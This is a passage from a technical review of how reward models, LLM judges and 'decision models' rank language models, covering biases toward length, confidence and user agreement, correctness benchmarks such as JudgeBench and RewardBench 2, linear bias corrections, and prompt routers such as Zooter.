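These biases are large. For a model that wins half of its human votes, an error of 8 percentage points in the win rate corresponds to about 56 points on Arena's scale, and an error of 14 to about 100. Noise in the votes can explain only a little of this, because each model's average covers about 33 opponents and several thousand votes. Differences between the prompts may explain more, because the votes came without their prompts and Gera and colleagues had to assume that their 500 prompts were similar enough to the ones people had voted on.

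Judges that treat language models more unevenly tend to rank them less accurately. The correlation between uneven treatment (δ) and rank correlation is −0.56 over all 48 judges, and works out to about −0.88 among the eight reward models. Eurus-RM-7B has the most uneven treatment and the worst ranking, and it also ranked language models badly on the PPE votes. Over all the judges, more decisive ones tend to rank better (a correlation of 0.55). Among the reward models alone, more decisive ones tend to rank worse, but eight are too few to be sure.

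Many judges also shared the same biases, so averaging the verdicts of several judges would not remove them. Most strongly overrated a model called Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

### LLM judges from three companies

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, November 2026) shows how much rankings can depend on the choice of judge. Han and Kim had five LLM judges compare answers from 4,000 Arena votes between nine language models. These judges are not reward models, so the results are useful here only for comparison. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the verdicts, but they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

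They measured agreement on single votes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.217. A judge that never called ties would get this score by agreeing with 61% of votes, if wins were split evenly between the two sides. The real judges called ties in 12% to 22% of cases, mostly because their verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The votes included no ties, so each tie a judge called counted as a disagreement.

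| LLM judge | κ with votes | Rank correlation (Kendall) | Pairs of models in the voters' order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 |

Han and Kim predicted a median rank correlation above 0.8, based on the common view that judges can be wrong about many individual votes and still rank models well, but the median was 0.667. GPT-6 Luna's ranking was close to random, possibly because its reasoning was turned off. The two larger Claude models matched voters less well than the small one did. Han and Kim suggest that the larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do.

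The judges had systematic preferences for particular companies' models, but not always for their own company's. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' models more than voters did, while Haiku marked its own company's models down. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but gave Anthropic's an extra 0.245 of a vote per comparison, enough to raise a 50% win rate to almost 75%. Gera and colleagues had also found that some LLM judges favoured themselves, but not consistently. For example, Llama-3-70B favoured itself by 14 points when asked for a score out of 100, but not at all when asked whether an answer was good.

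Checking one judge against another helped only partly. Luna's results were statistically significant for 14 of the 23 pairs on which voters had a clear preference, and seven of those 14 were right. When a second judge from another company had to agree, eight conclusions remained and seven were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two best judges, were each right about 22 of the 23 pairs and wrong about the same one.

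### Length, hedging and agreement

Reward models can also be biased by specific traits that differ between language models. Fein and colleagues tested three: how long the answers are, how often they express doubt, and how readily they agree with the user. They checked the reward models' scores against correct answers instead of votes, so an error in these tests is not necessarily an error in predicting preference.

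| Reward model | Prefers a short correct answer to a wrong one | Prefers a long correct answer to a wrong one | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged, in points | Sides with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
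| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school math questions. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a version of the correct answer rewritten to about 477 words. DeBERTa did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the lengths were similar, but it scored the long correct answer higher 84% of the time. The four newer reward models were 7 to 25 percentage points less accurate when the correct answer was long. Their developers had tried to remove the earlier preference for length, and the researchers think they overcorrected. Errors introduced in the rewriting could also explain some of the loss.

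Suppose two language models get every math question right, one briefly and one at length, and a third gives short wrong answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B would score the brief model's answers higher than the third's 81% of the time, but the wordy model's only 56% of the time. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, however, newer reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. The effect of length therefore depends on the subject as well as the reward model, so a single correction for length may help on one set of prompts and do harm on another.

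Hedging had a larger effect. The researchers took questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer. On average, the share of questions on which the reward models preferred the correct answer to a wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points. They penalised hedging even when the answer was wrong. Given the same wrong answer to a math question with and without a hedge, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version less than 1% of the time. A language model that admits uncertainty would therefore do badly in a comparison with one that states its guesses confidently.

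For the third trait, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model had got right without one. The five reward models then gave the user's wrong answer the highest score in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. A reward model like this will overrate a language model that tells users what they want to hear. Its scores may still predict users' votes well, since users in trials also preferred OpenAI's flattering update of GPT-4o.

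### What a linear correction can remove

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining the reward models. Their method works on the hidden state h, the list of numbers from which the head computes the score. To find the direction in which length changes the hidden state, they average h over long correct answers, subtract the average over short ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. They call this direction a probe, p. They then subtract from each hidden state the part that lies along it:

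h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This α is the strength of the correction, usually 1, and is unrelated to decisiveness. If the head is a weighted sum with weights w, the correction lowers the score by α(w · p)(p · h). Suppose α is 1, w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The long answer then loses 1.5 points and the short one loses 0.5, which removes a one-point advantage that came from length alone. If the reward model penalises length, w · p is negative and the correction raises the long answer's score.

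This method reduced the average accuracy loss caused by hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. It also removed most of the length bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56% to 76%, and DeBERTa's fell from 84% to 47%, close to its accuracy on short ones. Only Skywork-Llama-8B showed no significant change. The method was less reliable at reducing the bias toward answers in certain positions in a list of options, which fell clearly in three of the five reward models.

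Together, the corrections for length, hedging and position reduced accuracy elsewhere only slightly, lowering the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The gains in practical use were also small. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to math questions, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

The strength of the correction can also matter. In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they could answer. A full correction raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias.

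The correction did not work well on reward models' tendency to agree with users. On one set of questions, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with a user's wrong suggestion, from 37% to 16%. But when the reward model had been wrong and the user suggested the right answer, the correction also reduced how often it accepted the suggestion, from 57% to 17%. On math questions, the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B side with wrong suggestions more often, 89% of the time instead of 76%.

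Fein and colleagues also argue that style is too entangled with content for a simple correction to work, but their evidence is weaker here. They trained a linear classifier to detect style from the hidden state and measured its performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Removing a single direction lowered the AUC in all five reward models, from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for length. This suggests that a correction is worth trying, though it doesn't prove that one would make the scores fairer.

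These corrections may not improve forecasts of human preference. If voters also like confident answers, a reward model that no longer rewards confidence will predict their votes less accurately, even though it judges correctness better.

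## Choosing the correct answer rather than the preferred one

Reward models learn from people's choices, and people sometimes choose a wrong answer. In the second half of PPE, Frick and colleagues tested whether reward models can still identify the right answer, using questions whose answers a program can check.

### Five tests with checkable answers

The questions come from five established benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Four language models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, each wrote 32 answers to every question in a random sample. Frick and colleagues dropped most of the questions on which a model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. A rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess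 after nonsensical reasoning.

This left 2,555 sets of 32 answers. The researchers drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from each set and counted how often a reward model scored the correct answer higher. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows six of the nine reward models in the published results.

| Predictor | Knowledge | Math | Graduate science | Code | Instructions | Average |
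|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68% | 70% | 57% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 63% | 53% | 59% | 54% | 56% |
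| Always the longer answer | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

Athene-RM-70B averaged 69%, and the other eight reward models averaged 56% to 64%. On graduate science questions, all nine scored 53% to 59%, close to guessing.

Always choosing the longer answer predicts about 60% of the PPE votes, but it finds the correct answer only 46% of the time. On code it is right 31% of the time, so always choosing the shorter program would be right about 69% of the time. Only Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B does better. When Frick and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 32 programs, many models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had studied.

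LLM judges did better when their instructions made them work on the problem first, a step that reward models don't have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct math answer 86% of the time with the Arena-Hard instructions, which tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, and 63% of the time with the AlpacaEval instructions.

### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *JudgeBench*, on the idea that a model that often gets a question wrong will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, graded the answers, and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. A second language model checked the grading, because the automatic grader sometimes rejected a correct answer for its formatting. The final test has 350 pairs of right and wrong answers,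 with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on code.

Of the five reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B chose the correct answer most often, 64.3% of the time. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 63.4% and InternLM2-7B-Reward 59.4%. With 350 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, so the order of these three is uncertain. On code, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

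GPT-4o scored only 56.6% as a judge, but the scoring method favours the reward models. Tan and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as an error. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, while a reward model that guessed at random would score 50%.

Judging an answer was about as hard as producing one. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions itself, close to its score as a judge. It was better at judging math than at solving it (75% against 59%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (60% against 74%).

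### Answers from different language models

Both tests pair answers from the same language model. Tan and colleagues did this because a weaker model's mistakes might be too easy to spot and because a judge could favour one model's style, or its own. This makes the tests better measures of whether a reward model recognises a correct answer. But when the answers come from two different language models, style can again affect which one the reward model prefers.

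Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, A alone is right on 28 questions and B alone on 18. On the other 54, both are right or both are wrong. A reward model that finds the correct answer 65% of the time will prefer A's answer on 24.5 of the 46 questions that only one model got right:

28 × 0.65 + 18 × 0.35 = 24.5

If the reward model splits the other 54 evenly, A wins 51.5% of the comparisons. If it favours B's style and picks A on only 40% of the 54, A wins 46% and ranks second. PPE and JudgeBench measure the 65% but not the 40%. A style preference can also help produce the correct ranking, because a reward model that favours A's style would rank A first even if it could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

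RM-Bench, another test of reward models, varies style by pairing plain and elaborate versions of better and worse answers. The table gives accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for two older reward models and two of their own.

| Reward model | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
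| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The older reward models score near or below chance when the worse answer is more elaborate. A test that uses only answers in the same style would miss this weakness, which matters when one of the language models being compared writes elaborate wrong answers.

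### Newer reward models

Newer reward models are better at both picking correct answers and predicting votes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 83.4% on PPE's checkable questions and the Qwen3-8B version averages 75.1%, compared with 64.4% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The Llama version also chose the correct answer in 275 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, or 78.6%. As with the votes, some of these questions may have leaked into the training data.

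Across the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, accuracy on PPE's votes has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on its checkable questions. Across the eight older open reward models in the same comparison, the correlation is only 0.15, although their accuracies on votes all lie within five points of each other, which would weaken any correlation. Better data and a stronger base model seem to help with both tasks, but among reward models of similar strength, the one that predicts votes better may be no better at finding the correct answer.

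*RewardBench 2*, which also found a slight preference for related language models, makes the task harder by asking for the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Five sets of prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety and staying on topic, and a sixth has questions with several correct answers. Most of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, and the answers come from 20 language models or from people. In some subjects, the labels are less certain than labels checked by a program. For factual accuracy, for example, an answer is labeled accurate or inaccurate when two LLM judges agree.

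In the original results, the best reward models picked the right answer about 81% of the time on factual accuracy and 71% on math, but only 45% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B later raised these figures to 85%, 78% and 66%. Picking the right answer from four is harder than picking it from two. A reward model that does so 78% of the time would prefer the right answer to a randomly chosen wrong one between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on how many wrong answers outscore the right one when it fails.

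### Decision models as judges

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of what it calls "System One" models. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the name "decision models". A decision model reads a text and a question about it, and returns probabilities instead of writing an answer. The question can be yes-or-no, a choice between options, or a rating on a scale. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, says TypeSafe trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities.

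A user gives the decision model a prompt and two answers, and asks which answer is better. The model returns a probability, such as 70% that the first is better. As with an LLM judge, the user can change the criteria by rewording the question, but the order of the answers can affect the result.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared Jev with reward models. On JudgeBench, Jev 1.13 scored 78.6%, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B 71.1%, and PairRM, an older model that ranks pairs, 54.3%. On the original RewardBench, where more of the pairs are ordinary chat, the Skywork model led slightly, 94.0% to 92.5%. On RM-Bench pairs whose worse answer was more elaborate, Jev scored 76.6%, the Skywork model 70.6%, and GPT-6, an LLM judge, 90.1%.

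Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models, including a newer Jev. The study included no ordinary reward models, but it used the same 350 JudgeBench pairs.

| Judge | Type | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | reward model | 63.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model | 71.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 78.6% |
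| Kev-4B | decision model | 66.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | decision model | 82.3% |
| d1-ultra | decision model | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | LLM judge | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | LLM judge | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | LLM judge | 94.7% |

The best decision models beat the best of these reward models on JudgeBench, but apparently not on RewardBench 2. Subramanian ran four decision models on 1,763 RewardBench 2 prompts, which is how many the benchmark has without its questions that have several correct answers. The best model, d1-ultra, got 87.5% right. On the other five subjects, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 89.2% if the results from Liu and colleagues are weighted by the number of prompts in each subject. More than half of those prompts test safety or staying on topic, and reward models were already good at both.

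Li and colleagues found a similar split between Jev and GPT-6. Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 when the text itself showed which answer was better, as with chat quality or refusing a harmful request. It was less accurate when the judge had to work something out, scoring 68.4% on logic puzzles compared with GPT-6's 95.9%. Subramanian's results suggest that this gap comes from a lack of reasoning rather than from model size. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it had to answer at once and 84.0% when it could reason first. Reward models also judge without working through the problem, so they probably have the same weakness.

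A reference answer can supply the reasoning cheaply. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short one for each question, then asked the decision models whether each candidate answer reached the same conclusion as the reference. Eleven of the 14 then scored 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench, about as well as the judges that reason. This method suits comparing many language models on the same prompts, because all their answers to a prompt can be checked against the same reference. Writing a reference and checking 16 answers with Jev cost about half a cent per prompt, a sixteenth of the cost of having GPT-5.6 reason about each answer. But the method needs questions with a definite answer. On RewardBench 2, Jev 1.14 scored 75.4% when checking answers against a reference, compared with 81.7% when choosing between them directly.

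Another option is to use reasoning only when the cheap judge has low confidence. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was above a threshold and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. On 570 new pairs testing correctness, drawn from PPE and JudgeBench, this matched GPT-6's accuracy, but 74% of the pairs still had to go to GPT-6.

### When voters prefer the wrong answer

Suppose an Arena user writes that they tested positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and that the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. They ask how likely they are to have the disease. Model A replies in two sentences that the chance is about 9%. Model B gives 99%, followed by a kind, well-organised page on what to do next.

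Model A is right. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 999 of the 99,900 healthy people. So 9% of the people who test positive (99 of 1,098) are ill. Many visitors will not do this calculation, so suppose 65 in 100 vote for B.

A reward model trained on such votes should score B's answer about 0.62 higher, because σ(0.62) is 0.65. This predicts the vote perfectly but picks the wrong answer, and training on more votes of the same kind would not help.

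Someone who wants to know where a model will rank on Arena, or which of two versions users will like better, needs a forecast of users' votes. A clinic choosing a model to answer patients' questions needs to know which answer is correct, since patients may act on it. A poem or a birthday message usually has nothing to verify, so preference is the natural standard. If code has good tests, a developer can run them and doesn't need a reward model to judge correctness. The hard cases are questions that have a right answer but no program to check it. For these, a judge that reasons, or a reference answer from an expert, is safer than a reward model trained on votes.

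Predicting human votes well is weak evidence that a model can choose the correct answer. Subramanian also tested the 14 decision models on human votes from the study by Zheng and colleagues. The models predicted 80% to 86% of those votes, but their scores on JudgeBench differed by up to 18 points. Kev-4B predicted 80.2% of the votes but found the correct answer on JudgeBench only 66.6% of the time.

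Frick and colleagues trained language models with nine reward models and found that a reward model's accuracy in predicting human votes was a better predictor of the trained model's Arena score than its accuracy on checkable questions. Math was the most predictive of the five checkable subjects. When they adjusted the Arena scores for style, the measures based on votes became slightly less predictive, while those based on correctness remained as predictive as before. Arena's default ratings now adjust for style, so a developer who wants a high rank there has some reason to look at both kinds of accuracy.

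## Predicting a model's reward before it answers

A reward model can only compare answers that already exist, so every language model must answer a prompt before the reward model can pick the best answer. A developer can afford this when ranking a few models on a few thousand prompts, but a company with millions of users can hardly generate every model's answer to every prompt and discard all but one. It needs a router, which picks a language model from the prompt alone. Since 2023, several groups have trained routers on reward model scores, which are much cheaper to collect than human votes.

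### Zooter

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Routing to the Expert*, built an early router of this kind, called Zooter, at the Chinese company Alibaba. Six open language models of the same size each answered the same 47,986 prompts. Four were general chatbots, one specialised in code and one in math. A reward model, QwenRM, scored the answers, and a function called softmax turned each prompt's six scores into shares that add up to 1:

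share of model i = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(r₆))

If three models' answers scored 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. With only two models, the softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula, and each model's share is its predicted win probability. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged, so the prompt-dependent constant has no effect.

The router is a language model with 86 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the models it chooses between. It reads the prompt and predicts six shares. Training reduces the KL divergence between these and the shares computed from the scores. After training, the router sends each prompt to the model with the largest predicted share, so only that model has to answer.

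A single score is a noisy guide to which model suits a prompt. Lu and colleagues put the noise down to the reward model's uncertainty, but some of it must also be luck, since a model may happen to write an unusually good or bad answer. To smooth the scores, they had a program tag each prompt by subject and type of task, and averaged each model's scores over all prompts with the same tag. They then mixed the two:

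smoothed score = β × score on this prompt + (1 − β) × average score for the tag

Suppose model A's poem scores 3 and model B's scores 1, but across all poetry prompts A averages 1.5 and B averages 2. With β = 0.3, the smoothed scores are 1.95 for A and 1.70 for B, and A's share falls from 88% to 56%.

The researchers tested Zooter on 26 sets of questions. GPT-4 judged the answers on 23 of them, and the other three had checkable answers. They ranked each method on every set and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better. Without smoothing (β = 1), Zooter's mean rank was 2.34. With tag averages alone (β = 0) it was 2.06, and with β = 0.3 it was 1.97. The router therefore benefited mostly from learning which model suits which kind of prompt, and the scores on individual prompts added only a little.

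The main results compare Zooter with single models and with reward models that choose among all six written answers.

| Method | Mean rank | Sets on which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| QwenRM chooses among six written answers | 1.58 | 67% |
| WizardLM for every prompt | 1.83 | 25% |
| Zooter | 1.94 | 44% |
| Llama-2-Chat for every prompt | 2.23 | 31% |
| OpenAssistant reward model chooses among six written answers | 3.42 | 19% |

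The shares in the last column add up to more than 100%, evidently because Lu and colleagues ranked each method separately against the six language models. They describe Llama-2-Chat as the best single model and report that Zooter beat it. But WizardLM had a better mean rank than both, so sending every prompt to WizardLM would have done slightly better by that measure. Zooter did come first more often, though a little of that advantage may come from the choice of β, which they seem to have based on results from the same tests.

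On the three sets with checkable answers, WizardLM scored 44.2 on average and Zooter 34.2. QwenRM, the reward model whose scores were used to train Zooter, scored only 38.6 even with access to all six answers. Always choosing the best of the six would have scored 75.3. A router trained on reward models' scores thus shares their weakness at finding correct answers.

### Predicting the average score

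Hasanaliyev and colleagues, who first presented their work at a machine learning workshop in 2025, used a simpler method than Zooter. They predicted each model's expected reward separately instead of predicting shares for all the models together.

The experiment used 1,000 prompts from each of four categories: coding, math, instruction following and general chat. Five language models answered every prompt 32 times, which makes 640,000 answers. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion, and the older Gemma with 7 billion. Three small reward models then scored the answers: GRM-2B, InternLM2-7B and one from the OpenAssistant project. For each prompt, language model and reward model, the number to predict is the average of the 32 scores. Averaging removes most of the random variation between answers. If scores for answers to one prompt have a standard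 deviation of 1, the average of 32 has a standard error of about 0.18.

To make a prediction from the prompt, the researchers used an embedding model, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 1,024), with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The predicted expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each language model has its own set of weights, chosen to make

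average of (predicted − actual expected reward)² + a penalty on large weights

as small as possible, a method known as ridge regression. The researchers fitted the weights on half of the prompts and tested the predictions on the other half.

They measured success by R², which compares the predictions' squared errors with those from always predicting the average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the average, and a negative value means worse. The table gives the range of R² across the five language models.

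| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Math | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Predictions of the OpenAssistant reward model's scores account for about half of the variation over all prompts and a fair part of it within every category. Predictions for the other two reward models are close to useless in some categories. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to math prompts, the predictions of GRM-2B's scores were clearly worse than a constant guess. The R² for Llama 3.1 8B and GRM-2B over all prompts is still 0.45, because GRM-2B gives most math answers similar scores. As long as the predictor identifies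 a math prompt, its errors on the small differences between those scores have little effect on the overall R².

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two speculative reasons why the scores were predictable despite the prompt-dependent constants. Training sets usually contain many prompts with only a few answers each, which may push a reward model toward a single scale for all prompts. Some kinds of answer, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

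### Good prompts or good models

A high R² does not show that the predictions can tell one language model from another. Suppose the expected rewards of models A and B on a prompt x are

A: q(x) + d(x) and B: q(x) − d(x)

Here q(x) is the part of the reward that the two models share, such as how easy the prompt is or the constant the reward model adds for that prompt, and d(x) determines which model is better. Suppose q and d are uncorrelated, q has variance 9, and d has mean 0 and variance 1. A predictor that has learned q perfectly and nothing about d then has an R² of 9/10 for both models. But it predicts the same reward for A and B on every prompt, so a router that relies on it can do no better than choosing at random.

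A low R² can also mislead. If q is unpredictable and d is easy to predict, the R² will be poor for both models, but the predicted difference between their rewards will be very accurate. This happens because ridge regression weights depend linearly on the rewards they are fitted to. When two predictors use the same prompts and the same penalty, subtracting one from the other gives exactly the predictor that fitting the difference in rewards directly would give. Anything the two models' rewards share, including the constant, cancels out.

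A better test for a router is therefore whether the predictions separate the prompts on which one model wins from those on which it loses. For each pair of models, Hasanaliyev and colleagues recorded which one's answer scored higher on each test prompt. Their forecast was σ applied to the difference between the two predicted expected rewards. They evaluated it by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for style. Here, AUROC is the chance that the forecast for model 1 is higher on a random prompt that model 1 won than on a random prompt that it lost.

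A forecaster that gives model 1 the same chance on every prompt has an AUROC of 0.5, even if model 1 wins 80% of the time and the forecaster's accuracy is 80%. The predictor in the example would also have an AUROC of 0.5, despite its R² of 0.9.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues describe the AUROCs as high. They also trained classifiers directly on which of two models had won each prompt, and these did no better than the reward predictors. Each pair of models needs its own classifier, so five models require ten classifiers but only five reward predictors. Adding a sixth model requires five more classifiers or one more predictor.

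The AUROCs cover all four categories together, so some of the success could come from simple patterns, such as one model being better at math and the other at chat. Within categories, though, the predicted share of prompts on which each of the five models scored best was close to the share found using the reward model.

Ranking models on familiar kinds of prompt doesn't require such predictions, though. Fitting the weights for one language model took 64,000 scored answers, and the average of those scores already shows how well the model does on such prompts. The predictions are useful for choosing a model for each new prompt, or for estimating how well models will do on a set of prompts they have not answered.

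### From expected reward to win rate

A model with a higher expected reward should usually win more often, but how much more often depends on how widely its scores vary from one answer to the next. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove a lower limit. Let Δ be model 1's lead in expected reward on a prompt, and let s measure the spread of each model's scores. Then

P(model 1's answer scores higher) ≥ 1 − e^(−Δ²/4s²)

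The proof assumes that extreme scores are no more likely than under a bell curve with standard deviation s. Formally, both score distributions are sub-Gaussian, which means that for every number t, the average of e^(t × (score − mean)) is at most e^(s²t²/2).

Let D be model 1's score minus its rival's, which averages Δ. The two models answer independently, so the averages multiply, and the average of e^(−t(D − Δ)) is at most e^(s²t²). Multiplying by e^(−tΔ) shows that the average of e^(−tD) is at most

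e^(s²t² − tΔ)

Model 1 fails to score higher when D is zero or negative. In those cases e^(−tD) is at least 1 for any positive t. A quantity that is never negative cannot be 1 or more with a probability greater than its own average, so

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ e^(s²t² − tΔ)

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = Δ/(2s²), where the exponent equals −Δ²/(4s²). Subtracting this minimum from 1 gives the result.

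The limit is very conservative because it holds for every distribution that meets the condition. The table compares it with the actual chance when both models' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s.

| Lead in expected reward | Guaranteed chance of a higher score | Actual chance for bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 6% | 64% |
| 1s | 22% | 76% |
| 1.67s | 50% | 88% |
| 2s | 63% | 92% |
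| 3s | 89% | 98% |

The formula guarantees better odds than a coin flip only when the lead exceeds about 1.67s. It gives good reason to expect large leads to be reliable, but it is too weak to use as a forecast.

People also don't always prefer the answer with the higher score. Suppose each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and model 1's average is higher by 1. Model 1's answer then scores higher 76% of the time, and applying σ to the difference in averages gives 73%. But by the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose model 1 only about 68% of the time, which is the average of σ(D) over all the answers the two models might write. Predicting a win rate from expected rewards therefore requires accounting for the spread of the scores as well as their averages.

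If the scores are far from a bell curve, the model with the higher average can even lose most of the time. Suppose model A's answer scores 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while model B's always scores 1. A's expected reward is 2 and B's is 1, so a router that maximises expected reward will choose A. But B's answer scores higher 80% of the time. B would also win most votes, though by less: A's predicted win probability is

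0.2 × σ(9) + 0.8 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.42

The theorem allows for such cases. Scores between 0 and 10 always meet its condition with s = 5, and a lead of 1 then guarantees only that A has at least a 1% chance of getting the higher score.

In this example, A's average is high because of reward points that add almost no votes. An answer that beats its rival by 4 points should already get 98% of votes, so increasing the lead to 9 can add at most two percentage points. Hasanaliyev and colleagues acknowledge that expected reward works only if a model's answers to the same prompt have fairly similar scores. A forecaster who doubts that the scores are similar enough could instead predict a model's average win probability against a fixed opponent.

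### Routing by reward and cost

The best model for a prompt is often the most expensive, and a slightly better answer may not be worth the price. Hasanaliyev and colleagues therefore send each prompt to the model with the highest value of

predicted expected reward − λ × cost

They assume a model's cost is proportional to its number of parameters. The number λ is how much reward the user will give up to save one unit of cost.

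Suppose the predicted rewards for a prompt are 2.0 for a model with 70 billion parameters, 1.6 for one with 27 billion and 1.1 for one with 8 billion.

| λ (per billion parameters) | 70 billion | 27 billion | 8 billion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 70 billion |
| 0.01 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 27 billion |
| 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 8 billion |

Trying many values of λ produces a curve of quality against cost. The researchers measured quality by regret, which is the expected reward of the best model for a prompt minus that of the chosen model.

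Several simpler policies serve as baselines for the router. One sends every prompt to the same model, and another picks a model at random. A third shuffles the router's choices among the prompts. This keeps the total cost the same and breaks only the link between prompt and model, so any advantage the router has over this policy must come from reading the prompt. The most demanding comparison is with a policy that looks up each prompt's category, a label the router never gets, and sends the prompt to the model that did best in that category in the training data.

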